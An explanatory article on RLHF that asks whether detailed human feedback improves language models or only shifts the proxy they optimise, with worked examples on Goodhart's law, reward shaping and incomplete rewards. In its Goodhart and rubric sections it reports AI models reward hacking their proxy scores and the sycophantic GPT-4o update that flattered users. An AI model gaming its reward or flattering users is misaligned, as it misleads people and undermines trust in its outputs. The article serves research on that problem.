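# Does detailed human feedback improve AI models, or only change the targets they satisfy?

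## How human feedback trains a model, and what counts as improvement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI models on people's judgements of the models' outputs. Developers use it for qualities that people recognise more easily than they can define, such as helpfulness, clarity or tact. It is now used mainly in large language models, which generate text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. These models first learn to predict text from a vast collection of writing, and RLHF comes afterwards. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) illustrates the effect of this later training with the unfinished sentence "The president of the united states in 2006 was". A model with only the initial training names George W. Bush and then continues with scraps of unrelated web text, while a fully trained model gives his name and the dates of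 his two terms, then stops.

Human feedback is usually holistic, meaning that a person gives one verdict on a whole output, such as a thumbs-up, a single rating or a choice between two answers. With dense feedback, people record more by judging more parts of the output, judging more qualities or giving reasons. Training usually turns either kind of feedback into a number and then adjusts the model to raise that number, so detailed feedback can improve the model or only give it a more detailed target.

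### From a judgement to changed behaviour

The standard method follows InstructGPT, a model OpenAI described in 2022. Developers first train the model on about 10,000 example answers so that it answers questions instead of continuing them. From then on, the model being trained is called the *policy*, the reinforcement-learning term for a rule that assigns a probability to each possible action, which here is a whole answer.

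The policy writes two or more answers to the same prompt, which differ because it picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. People judge the answers, and developers train a *reward model* to predict those judgements. The reward model is usually a copy of the language model with a small extra layer that outputs a single score. InstructGPT's learned from comparisons on 33,000 prompts. Finally, the policy answers more prompts (a further 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely.

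No person reads the answers in that last stage. The score is a *proxy reward*: it stands in for the quality people want, and it is only as good as the reward model's guess. The guess is most reliable for answers like those that people judged, so developers add a penalty that keeps the policy near its starting point. The full objective is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)$$

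where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an answer, $r$ the reward model's score, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ a frozen copy of the policy as it was at the start. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ over the policy's own answers. If the policy writes some answer ten times as often as the starting model did, that answer costs it $\beta\ln 10$, or about $2.3\beta$, in reward. A large $\beta$ ties the policy down, while a small one leaves it free to chase the score. Policies that drift too far, as Lambert describes, can end up repeating themselves, switching languages or writing tidy mathematics with absurd answers.

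Some methods replace the reward model with a *judge*, a language model that scores outputs with or without written criteria. Others train the policy directly on preferences. All of these methods still use judgements, from people or a language model, as a stand-in for quality.

### Two ways to learn from a judgement

For choices between two answers, the usual tool is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. It gives each answer a hidden strength $r$ and takes the probability that a person prefers the chosen answer $y_c$ to the rejected answer $y_r$ to be $\sigma(r_c-r_r)$, where $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training minimises

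$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{BT}}=-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_c)-r(x,y_r)\big).$$

Suppose the reward model scores the chosen answer 1.2 and the rejected one 0.7. The difference of 0.5 gives a probability of 0.62 and a loss of 0.47. If training widens the difference to 2, the probability rises to 0.88 and the loss falls to 0.13. Adding ten points to both scores changes neither the probability nor the loss, because the formula uses only the difference.

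For ratings, the reward model predicts the number itself, and the loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SE}}=\big(\hat{s}(x,y)-s\big)^2.$$

If an annotator rates an answer 3 on a scale from 0 to 4 and the model predicts 2.2, the loss is $0.8^2=0.64$. A prediction of 2.8 lowers the loss to 0.04. When annotators rate several qualities, the model predicts a score for each, and training reduces the error on each score.

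Ratings and preferences record different information. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators rate pairs of answers on five attributes and also say which answer they preferred and how strongly. When both answers had the same helpfulness rating, annotators still showed a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases, a difference that the ratings didn't record. But a preference doesn't show how good either answer is, so the preferred answer may still be wrong, just less wrong than the other.

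### One answer, six judgements

A traveller asks whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 2 hours 35 minutes will get them to a 12:30 meeting, a 20-minute walk from the station. The model replies that 9:40 plus two hours is 11:40, that another 35 minutes makes 12:05, and that with the walk the traveller will arrive at 12:25, in time for the meeting. The second sum should be 12:15, so the traveller would arrive at 12:35, five minutes late.

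| Kind of feedback | What an annotator might record |
|---|---|
| Preference | A rival answer, which gives 12:35 and suggests an earlier train, is better |
| Attribute ratings (0 to 4) | Helpfulness 1, correctness 1, coherence 4, complexity 1, verbosity 1 |
| Error annotation | "12:05": arithmetic error, major |
| Step judgements | First step +1, second step −1, third step +1 |
| Critique | "The train arrives at 12:15, so you would be late. Look for an earlier one." |
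| Rubric | Gives 12:15 as the arrival time (5 points): no. Adds the walk (3): yes. Reaches the right verdict on the meeting (5): no. Shows the working (2): yes. Score: 5 out of 15 |

The preference gives the reward model almost no information about why one answer is better. The rival answer is correct, but it may also be longer and politer, and only many other comparisons can separate those explanations. Attribute ratings show that the fault is in correctness, not in the writing. Error annotation marks where the fault occurs in the text. Step judgements do too, but they need a convention for the third step, which reasons correctly from a wrong number. Lambert notes that such labels, typically −1, 0 or +1, record whether a step is correct and not necessarily whether the solution is on the right path. The third step in the table therefore gets a +1 even though its conclusion is false.

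A critique can contain the correction itself, which none of the numerical forms can. Unlike the other forms, a rubric is usually written for the prompt before anyone sees the answer. A judge then applies it, so it can cover only what its writer thought of. All six forms belong to a much larger family, which Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024) classify along nine dimensions in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*. They include demonstrations and corrections among the types, and regard the pairwise comparison as a very limited way for people to express what they want.

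### Reward density and feedback content

Ranking the rows of that table from sparse to dense would mix up two properties. *Reward density* is how often the model receives a reward within one output, whatever the reward measures. *Feedback content* is which qualities, errors or reasons the feedback identifies.

Feedback can become denser without containing more information. An outcome reward model predicts, at every token, whether the finished answer will be correct. To train one, developers label every token with the verdict on the finished answer. If the train answer has sixty tokens, all sixty get the label "wrong", including those in the first sum, which is right. The trained model may give different scores to different tokens, and those scores may be useful, but people have supplied only one judgement.

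Content can also rise while density stays the same. The rubric above holds four separate judgements, and the policy receives one number at the end. In the notation of Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, that number is typically a weighted sum,

$$r(x,y)=\sum_{k} w_k\, s(c_k,x,y),$$

where $s(c_k,x,y)$ is the score on criterion $c_k$ and $w_k$ its weight. In the train example, dividing by the total weight gives 5/15, or 0.33. An answer consisting only of the words "The train arrives at 12:15" also earns 5 points out of 15. One answer misleads the traveller and the other gives a true but incomplete reply, and the policy gets the same reward for both. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, treat this kind of compression as the root of the trouble with proxy rewards: many different behaviours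 share a score, and training drifts towards whichever of them is easiest to produce.

A developer who replaces preferences with step judgements adds information about the steps and also makes rewards arrive earlier and more often. If the new model is better, either change may be the cause. Extra rewards can also change which answer scores best overall, unless they meet certain conditions.

### Improvement, target shift and Goodhart's law

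A rising reward shows that training worked as an optimisation. Whether the model improved depends on three further questions:

1. Did the qualities that the feedback names rise, on a measure that played no part in training?
2. Did the qualities that it does not name hold steady?
3. Do people who do not see the criteria prefer the new outputs to the old?

*Improvement* means that the answer to all three questions is yes. *Target shift* means that the model gets better at what the feedback names, but the quality the feedback was meant to improve stays the same or gets worse. The people in the third question are not shown the criteria because people who have a list tend to look for what is on it.

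*Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a clear case of target shift in a legal-reasoning model. The proxy reward scored surface features of the answers, all of which moved in the desired direction. Over some 15,000 reward calculations, the proxy reward rose from −0.5 to +1.7 while the true reward stayed near zero. *Autorubric* (2026) reports a more encouraging result. Training on expert-written criteria for following instructions raised the average rubric score from 0.774 to 0.825 before it slipped back. Answers to the validation prompts became a third shorter, so the gain did not come from padding. On an outside test of instruction-following, scores for eight of nine instruction types held steady or rose, but the overall gain was small enough to be chance (p = 0.28), so the test provides weak evidence of improvement and no evidence of harm.

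Many models will fall between these two, because a model can improve on some parts of quality while getting worse on others. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a small language model to answer medical questions, with a strong judge applying rubrics. They then asked three leading AI models to compare its answers with the original model's. When these judges could see the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4%. On seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07 points, while factual correctness fell by 0.85, relevance by 1.10 and conciseness by 2.91. A user who wants every relevant point covered did gain something from this training, although overall quality fell by 1.02 points. These judges can only approximate people's preferences, because they are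 language models themselves.

The general principle is Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, writing about monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea through a rewording by Keith Hoskin to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it. Its familiar form is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". *Goodharting* is raising a proxy reward so far that it stops tracking the quality it stood for. A standard example is answer length. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to score length, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains that selecting on that score then yields longer answers that are no better. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application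 to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form, in which further optimisation is useless for the true goal, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They proved that which form occurs depends on the tail of the distribution of mismatches between measure and goal. Harm is likelier where very large mismatches are not too rare.

An example from *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) is small enough to work through by hand. A policy has three possible answers, which it gives with probabilities 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02. Their true acceptability is 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The proxy reward mixes acceptability with an irrelevant feature that the rare third answer has in abundance, and comes out at 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64. Between the two common answers the proxy picks the better one. Its highest score, though, goes to the worst answer of the three.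 Under the penalised objective above, the best policy multiplies each starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales, which gives these averages:

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Average proxy reward | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 0.59 | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0.64 | 0.40 |

Every row uses the same feedback and reward. Light optimisation improves the policy by moving probability from the second answer to the first. Heavier optimisation shifts probability to the third answer, which undoes the gain while the proxy reward keeps rising. A single training run can therefore improve a model early on and Goodhart it later, and the reward curve does not show when this change happens.

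Holistic feedback does not protect against this. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, after adding a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The update did well in internal evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. But it was markedly sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive decisions, and OpenAI began withdrawing it within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) concedes that the company had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the update even though some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Users with no list of criteria had preferred the new outputs, so the answer to the third question was favourable. The update failed on the second question because it made the model more sycophantic, which nobody was measuring.

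## When extra feedback changes what the model is trained to do

A reward given partway through an answer can help the policy find high-scoring answers sooner, or it can change which answers score highest. *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999) gives the condition that separates these cases. That result is about how often rewards are given. The theory about what rewards cover is less reassuring when they include only some of the qualities people want.

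### Rewards that cancel out

Reinforcement learning describes a task as a series of *states*. When a model writes, the state is the prompt plus the text so far. Suppose a developer gives each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its *potential*, which might be a guess at how promising the unfinished answer looks. Whenever the policy moves from state $s$ to state $s'$, it receives an extra reward of

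$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor that shrinks later rewards (for language models it is often 1, meaning no discount). Over an answer of $T$ steps, the extra rewards add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{t}\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. If the developer also sets the potential of every finished answer to zero, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains, which depends only on the prompt. The rewards of all answers to a prompt then shift by the same amount, so their ranking and the best policy stay the same. This also holds with the KL penalty, because the best penalised policy depends only on the differences between the rewards of answers to the same prompt.

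Suppose a three-sentence answer earns a final reward of 1. The developer sets the potential to 0 at the prompt, 0.2 after the first sentence, 0.5 after the second and 0 at the end. The extra rewards are the changes in potential, which are 0.2, 0.3 and −0.5. Adding the final reward of 1 to the last of these gives the three sentences rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5. The total is still 1, and only the timing of the reward has changed.

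A bonus of 0.1 for each correct sentence, by contrast, can change which answer earns the most. The three-sentence answer now earns 1.3 if all its sentences are correct, but a rambling answer with six correct sentences, which the reward model scored at only 0.8, earns 1.4. Any correct sentence that lowers the final score by less than 0.1 now raises the total reward. Models rewarded for each reasoning step have learned to add steps in the same way. The developer could make the bonus potential-based by subtracting the accumulated total at the end. Longer answers would then no longer gain from it.

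The lecture slides on the theorem, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), illustrate the danger with a bicycle. Each move earns −1 and reaching the goal earns 100. If every move towards the goal also earns a bonus of 3, a step forward earns 2 and a step back earns −1. Going back and forth then earns 1 per loop, so doing it forever earns more than reaching the goal. If the bonus came from a potential that rises by 3 with each step towards the goal, each step back would lose that 3 again, and the loop would earn −2, the same as without the bonus. Randløv and Alstrøm ran into this problem in 1998, when they rewarded a bicycle-riding agent for heading towards its goal but did not punish it for heading away. The agent rode in circles around the starting point.

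*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) proves, for a simple example, that even a slight reward for an intermediate goal can make it best to stay there and never go on to the final one. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse to their main result, that no other form of extra reward is safe in every case unless the developer knows more about the task.

A reward without that guarantee can still be useful. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had language models write extra rewards for agents in small grid worlds, and did not require the rewards to cancel. In one task, the agent had to find a key, open a door and reach a goal. It succeeded only 2.3% of the time without extra rewards, so even an imperfect hint helped a lot. With rewards that the language model had revised after short trial runs, it succeeded 97.6% of the time. But in another task, where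 the agent had to steer past lava, a first-draft reward cut the success rate from 64.4% to 38.2%.

Potential-based rewards affect how quickly a policy learns. Wiewiora proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* for algorithms that estimate what each action will earn. A learner that receives potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that receives none but starts with the potential built into its estimates, so a good potential gives the learner a head start. Klassen points out that the ideal potential is the reward the policy can expect from each state onwards. A reward model can roughly estimate this for an unfinished answer.

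### Dividing one score among many tokens

Reward models contain more information than the single score they output, and two methods use this information to reward the policy during the answer without collecting new judgements. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Chan, Sun and colleagues, 2024) uses the reward model's *attention weights*, which determine how much each token contributes to the model's representation of the answer. The weights add up to 1, so they can divide the final score among the tokens. If three sentences had total weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, a score of 1 would be split into rewards of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, as in the example above.

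On all three tasks tested, this method earned more reward during training than ordinary RLHF, although the difference in summarisation was slight (9.18 against 9.03). On positive film reviews, it matched ordinary training's best score in fewer than half the steps. A judge preferred its dialogue answers 69% of the time, so the faster optimisation improved the model's dialogue on a measure outside training. Much of the gain in dialogue can be explained by the model receiving reward at every token. Dividing the score evenly among all tokens, which adds no information, gave an average reward of 6.44, against 5.78 for ordinary training and 6.55 for dividing it according to the attention weights. On the film reviews, though, dividing the score evenly did worse than ordinary training.

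Chan and colleagues justify their method with the theorem on potentials, but their potential depends on the score of the finished answer, which isn't settled until the answer ends. The same conclusion follows more simply from the fact that, in their experiments, the pieces always add up to the original score, so every answer keeps its total. The dependence can still cause problems in practice, because common training algorithms credit each token only with the rewards from that point on. If nearly all the attention fell on the first word, later words that decided the score would get almost no credit for it.

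The other method does not have this problem. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *RED*, score the answer after every token and pay each token the change it makes:

$$\tilde r_t=R(x,y_{\le t})-R(x,y_{\le t-1}).$$

These rewards add up to the score of the full answer minus the score of the bare prompt. For example, the answer about the 9:40 train added 35 minutes to 11:40 and got 12:05. If the reward model gives the prompt 0.1, the text up to the first sum 0.4, the text up to the faulty second sum 0.2 and the whole answer −0.3, the three parts get rewards of 0.3, −0.2 and −0.5. The total is −0.4, which is the original score minus 0.1, and every other answer to that prompt is reduced by the same 0.1. The split puts some of the penalty on the faulty sum, but only because these invented scores drop there. A real reward model learns from finished answers and may misjudge an unfinished one.

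Both methods preserve the reward model's faults along with its ranking of answers. If the reward model scores long answers too highly, a long answer still gets a high total however the method divides it, and a policy that learns faster will learn to write long answers sooner. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that their method could worsen over-fitting to the reward model. They saw no sign of this, but did not explore it fully.

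The experiments with RED show how much reward and answer quality can diverge. Li and colleagues trained three base models to answer general questions and had GPT-4 compare their answers with those the same models gave before reinforcement learning.

| Base model | Reward: ordinary training → RED | GPT-4 wins minus losses: ordinary training → RED |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 1.455 → 3.475 | +2.0 → +39.0 points |
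| LLaMA3 | 3.965 → 5.625 | +12.5 → +13.0 points |
| Qwen2.5 | 4.155 → 4.504 | +6.5 → +5.0 points |

For LLaMA, the extra reward came with a large gain in judged quality. For LLaMA3, the reward rose by almost as much, but the judged margin barely changed because wins and losses both became more common. In all three runs, RED optimized the same target as ordinary training, only more effectively, and how much that helped depended on how much further gains on the target could still improve the model.

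The theorem guarantees only that two training runs share a best policy. They can still produce different models, because real training stops long before it finds that policy. In one of Li and colleagues' experiments, the reward was half the difference between a helpfulness score and a harm score. RED raised helpfulness from 1.33 to 2.27, but it also raised harm from 0.85 to 2.05, and the share of safe answers fell from 44% to 37%. By the combined measure, the model ended up slightly worse than under ordinary training.

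### Feedback that leaves some qualities out

Feedback on separate qualities changes the target, because the new reward covers only the qualities the developer named. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies the same problem in how workers are paid. In its model, workers divide their attention among several tasks, and a reward for one task draws attention away from the others. One of its examples is teachers whose pay depends on their students' test scores. Opponents of such schemes feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and communication to drill the skills on the test.

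Holmström and Milgrom (1991) proved that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when part of the work is easy to measure. Suppose a client can measure a builder's punctuality but not the builder's care, and the job is worthless without care. A builder who is willing to do some work without a bonus will, on a fixed wage, divide the time as the client asks. If the client adds a bonus for punctuality, the builder will put all of that time into being punctual. A language model earns no wage and saves no effort, but it starts reinforcement learning with good habits that no one is rewarding, and an incomplete reward puts those habits at risk.

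Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, turned this concern into a theorem about AI systems. It rests on these assumptions:

- People care about $L$ qualities, and true value rises with each of them.
- The qualities compete for a limited resource, so at the limit more of one means less of another.
- Each quality has a floor, a lowest possible level.
- The proxy reward rises with every quality it names and ignores the rest, and it names fewer than $L$.
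- Optimisation continues until the proxy reward is as high as it can go.

Under these assumptions, if optimisation settles at all, every unnamed quality ends up at its floor. Suppose one were still above its floor. The system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resource to increase a named quality. This would raise the proxy reward, so the reward could not yet have been at its maximum.

This outcome need not be a disaster, since the floor may be tolerable. By the paper's second theorem, the loss has no limit when, roughly, moving far enough in any direction leads to an impossible or undesirable state and at least one unnamed quality has a low enough floor. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two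 in the proxy. True value rises, levels off and then falls, and the same eventually happens with any other pair.

In a smaller example that can be worked by hand, a model has nine units of effort to divide among accuracy, completeness and concision. The true value of its answers is the sum of the square roots of the three amounts. Each further unit spent on one quality adds less than the one before, so an even split gives the highest value. The model starts with two units on accuracy, two on completeness and five on concision, and the feedback covers only accuracy and completeness.

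| Accuracy, completeness, concision | Measured score | True value |
|---|---|---|
| (2, 2, 5), the start | 2.83 | 5.06 |
| (3, 3, 3) | 3.46 | 5.20 |
| (4, 4, 1) | 4.00 | 5.00 |
| (4.5, 4.5, 0), the end | 4.24 | 4.24 |

The measured score rises from 2.83 to 4.24, while true value falls from 5.06 to 4.24. Mahmoud and colleagues found the same kind of target shift in their medical model, whose answers became more complete but much less concise.

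Naming fewer qualities would have been worse. With accuracy alone in the reward, training ends at (9, 0, 0), where true value is 3. Naming two qualities gives 4.24, and naming all three with equal weight gives the maximum of 5.20. Wider coverage therefore helps, but feedback on two of the three qualities still leaves this model worse than no training at all. That result depends on the starting point. The same incomplete feedback would improve a model that began with all nine units on concision, raising its true value from 3 to 4.24.

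The theorem doesn't require a written list, so it also applies to holistic feedback such as the thumbs-up ratings behind the sycophantic GPT-4o. Whether detailed feedback is better depends on whether its list covers more of what matters than people notice at a glance.

### How far the assumptions hold

Real training rarely runs to the limit, because developers stop early and the KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point. In the nine-unit example, true value is highest at (3, 3, 3) and stays above its starting level until about (3.85, 3.85, 1.3). By then, the model has made more than three-quarters of its total gain in measured score. Incomplete feedback can therefore still improve the model if developers know when to stop, but the measured score alone does not show when that is.

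Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell have a result for this early stretch. They define a quality's *sensitivity* as the true value gained per unit of the shared resource spent on it. If the feedback covers the most sensitive qualities and the system does not waste resources, small enough increases in the proxy reward will raise true value. At (2, 2, 5) the sensitivities are 0.35 for accuracy and completeness and 0.22 for concision, so the feedback covered the right pair. At (3, 3, 3) all three are equal, and beyond that point concision is the most sensitive. A developer who noticed this could change the list before any harm was done, but would have to keep measuring concision while the reward left it out.

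The fixed budget is the most doubtful assumption. Training can make a model better at several things at once, especially if it started out poor. But the budget must grow substantially to make up for the neglected quality. If training on accuracy and completeness also enlarged the budget from 9 units to 12, the model would end at (6, 6, 0) with a true value of 4.90, still below where it started. It would break even at about 12.8 units, an increase of more than 40%.

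Some qualities also support each other directly. A model that learns to check its facts may drop unsupported padding, and so become more concise without any reward for concision. Holmstrom and Milgrom worked out what this means for pay. Suppose a worker does some of both tasks, one measured and one not, and pay carries no risk. The best rate of pay for the measured task is then

$$\alpha_1=B_1-B_2\,\frac{C_{12}}{C_{22}},$$

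where $B_1$ and $B_2$ are the benefits of a little more measured and unmeasured work. $C_{22}$ is how quickly the unmeasured task becomes harder as the worker does more of it, and $C_{12}$ is how much work on one task adds to the difficulty of the other. Set $B_1$, $B_2$ and $C_{22}$ to 1. If the tasks compete, with $C_{12}=0.5$, the best rate is 0.5, half of what the measured task is worth by itself. If they support each other, with $C_{12}=-0.5$, it is 1.5. By the same reasoning, a developer should reward a quality strongly when it brings others along, and cautiously when it crowds them out. Which of these happens is something to find out by experiment for each pair of qualities.

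Two other assumptions make the theory too optimistic. One is that the danger lies only in what the list omits. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) studies proxies that include every quality but trade them off at the wrong rates. It proves that if resources are limited, any outcome where no quality can rise without another falling is the best outcome under some such proxy, however little people like it. In the paper's example, a restaurant agent trained to care about both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction may end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely. In the nine-unit example, weights of 5, 5 and 1 lead to about (4.4, 4.4, 0.2) and a true value of 4.62, again below the start. The theorem shows that harmful weightings exist, not that developers are likely to choose them, though every rubric does require someone to choose weights.

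The theorem about missing qualities also assumes that the proxy measures the named qualities correctly. But a reward model's accuracy score may rise when an answer sounds confident or lists references. Training can then raise that score while making answers less concise and no more accurate.

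## Choosing what to ask annotators for

A reward model learns the patterns in annotators' labels, including their mistakes. Precise judgements often take longer to make than vague ones, and every form of feedback leaves some faults that annotators cannot report. Developers can learn much of this before training a model.

### Marking errors or correcting them

For *Correct Me If You Can*, Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) recruited ten native German speakers with advanced English, eight of them students of translation or interpreting. Each worked on German machine translations of 300 sentences from TED talks, correcting 100, marking the wrong words in another 100, and choosing between the two methods for each of the remaining 100. They also annotated 15 extra repeated sentences, which showed how consistent each person's annotations were.

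| | Marking | Correcting |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 |
| Agreement between annotators | 0.201 | 0.542 |
| Agreement of annotators with themselves | 0.522 | 0.820 |
| Sentences left untouched | 26.2% | 0.29% |

Correcting a sentence took about five times as long as marking it. Agreement here means Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It compares the share of words that annotators marked or changed in each sentence, so two people who marked different words could still count as agreeing.

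Corrections were more consistent, but annotators changed something in almost every sentence, even where the translation was already accurate and fluent. They also missed errors that read smoothly. When the machine translation changed the name of a program, cadnano, to "Caboano", the annotator didn't correct it.

Marking misses a different kind of error, because people can only mark words that are there. One translation dropped the word "ordinarily", which left the annotator nothing to click on. Wrong word order was also hard to mark. An unmarked sentence could therefore be perfect or lack an important word, and a model trained on the marks gets the same reward in both cases. Annotators seem to have noticed this problem. When they could choose between marking and correcting, they marked 61.9% of sentences. The policy they described most often was to correct a sentence when words were missing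 or out of order and to mark it when a word was wrong.

Kreutzer and colleagues then trained the translation model on about 1,040 sentences of each kind. From corrections, it learned to reproduce the corrected sentence. From markings, it learned by maximising

$$\sum_{t}\delta_t\,\log p(\hat y_t\mid x,\hat y_{<t}),$$

where $\hat y_t$ is the $t$-th word of its own translation and $\delta_t$ is +0.5 for an unmarked word and −0.5 for a marked one. This makes the unmarked words more likely and the marked ones less likely. The table gives the number of edits, per 100 words, that would turn the model's translations of new sentences into independent reference translations.

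| Training data | Edits needed (lower is better) |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 58.6 |
| All corrections | 57.4 |
| One fifth of the corrections | 57.9 |
| All markings | 57.4 |
| One score per sentence, computed from the markings | 57.6 |
| Random marks | 58.1 |

Markings worked as well as corrections with about a fifth of the effort, and better than the smaller set of corrections that annotators could have made in the same time. This advantage appeared only after about five and a half hours of annotation, and the full set of corrections did slightly better on another automatic measure.

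Three bilingual raters also compared 120 translations from each trained model with the original model's. They preferred the model trained on corrections in 49.1% of cases and the original in 34.7%. They preferred the model trained on markings in 43.0% and the original in 36.4%. This is some evidence of real improvement from both kinds of feedback, although the margin for markings is narrow for such a small sample.

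The last two rows of the table separate the value of knowing where the errors are from the value of knowing how bad the sentence is. When every word in a sentence got the same score, the model gained 1.0 points, compared with 1.2 from word-by-word marks, so most of the benefit didn't depend on the exact position of the errors. But annotators had produced that score by looking for errors word by word, and a quick rating of the whole sentence might have been much less accurate. Even random marks brought a gain of 0.5 points, so part of the benefit didn't depend on human judgement.

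### What an overall verdict misses

A summary is faithful to its source only if the source supports every sentence. In *Averaging Bias*, Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026) asked whether people apply this rule when they give a whole summary one label. Their data had no human labels for individual sentences, so they had five language models judge each one. They then compared the human label with the lowest sentence score, which matches the rule, and with the average, which can stay high despite an occasional error. If one sentence in three is wrong, the lowest score is 0 and the average is 0.67.

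On two of the four datasets, human labels followed the average more closely whichever of the five models judged the sentences. On the other two, this held for three of the models. In one dataset, 40% of the summaries that people had called faithful contained a sentence that all five models flagged as unsupported, compared with 2% in another. A person checked samples of the flagged sentences and found that 50% to 89% were real errors, depending on the dataset. A reward model trained on such labels can learn to reward answers that are only mostly correct.

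One remedy is to have annotators look for errors first and give the overall verdict afterwards. In the scheme that Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) propose in *Error Span Annotation*, people mark minor and major errors in a translation, use a special tag for anything missing, and then score the passage from 0 to 100. The tag fills the gap that Kreutzer's annotators had complained about. (The annotation scheme of Fine-Grained RLHF, a method of training language models on marked errors, also has a category for missing information.)

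Kocmi and colleagues compared their scheme with a fuller one in which trained experts also classify every error by type. They used an earlier expert evaluation of 13 sets of translations as the standard. Both schemes agreed with that standard about which set was better in 94.9% of pairs, but the simpler one took less time and didn't need experts. The annotators' final scores also ranked the translations better than scores computed from the errors they marked, so it was worth asking for an overall score even after they had marked the errors.

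Error counts depended heavily on the choice of annotators. Experts in the earlier evaluation had marked 3.37 errors per passage, while the experienced annotators hired by Kocmi and colleagues marked 0.53 under the same scheme. Both groups ranked the translations in much the same order, but if a developer pooled their error counts, differences between passages would mostly reflect which group had annotated them.

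Developers may save little money by having software mark the errors and people check its work. *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025) found that a second pass improves existing marks, whether they come from people or software, but that checking automatic marks took only 12% less time than starting afresh for Chinese–English translations and 2% less for English–German. *Bias in the Loop* (2025) found that people who check suggested labels have a weak tendency to report too few errors, which saves them work, and that bonuses for the best performers made no meaningful difference. The software of that period also couldn't replace people altogether. In *Guiding Large Language Models to Post-Edit Machine Translation with Error Annotations*, Ki and Carpuat (2024) found that the marks of two automatic tools overlapped with human marks in only 24 to 42 translations per sample of 200.

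### Which qualities to name

Rating qualities separately raises another problem, because someone has to choose the qualities. Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, tested how this choice affects reward models for AI-generated images. They used about 5,000 images, each rated from 1 to 4 by nine people for a particular use, such as a phone background or a T-shirt.

One reward model learned to predict the average rating directly. The other first predicted 12 attributes and then combined them in a weighted sum. Eight attributes described the picture: distorted, photorealistic, bright, captivating, chaotic, visually compelling, disturbing and funny. The other four recorded whether the picture matched the objects, descriptions, actions and relations in the prompt. AI models, rather than people, supplied all the attribute labels, so the experiment tests whether naming qualities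 helps but provides little evidence about how well people can judge them.

The attribute-based model predicted people's ratings of new images less accurately than the direct model did. Collins and colleagues then had both reward models choose among newly generated images and collected 194 pairs on which the two disagreed sharply. Human judges favoured the direct model's choice in 25.6% of votes and the attribute-based model's choice in 24.9%, and were unsure in 49.5%. The difference in accuracy therefore had no visible effect on how much people liked the chosen images, although a test in which about half the votes are "unsure" could easily miss a small effect.

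The predictions may be poor because the AI-supplied labels don't match what people see. Another possible reason is that the design reduces everything the model knows about an image to 12 numbers. If people care about composition and no attribute reflects it, the weighted sum cannot use it, but the direct model can.

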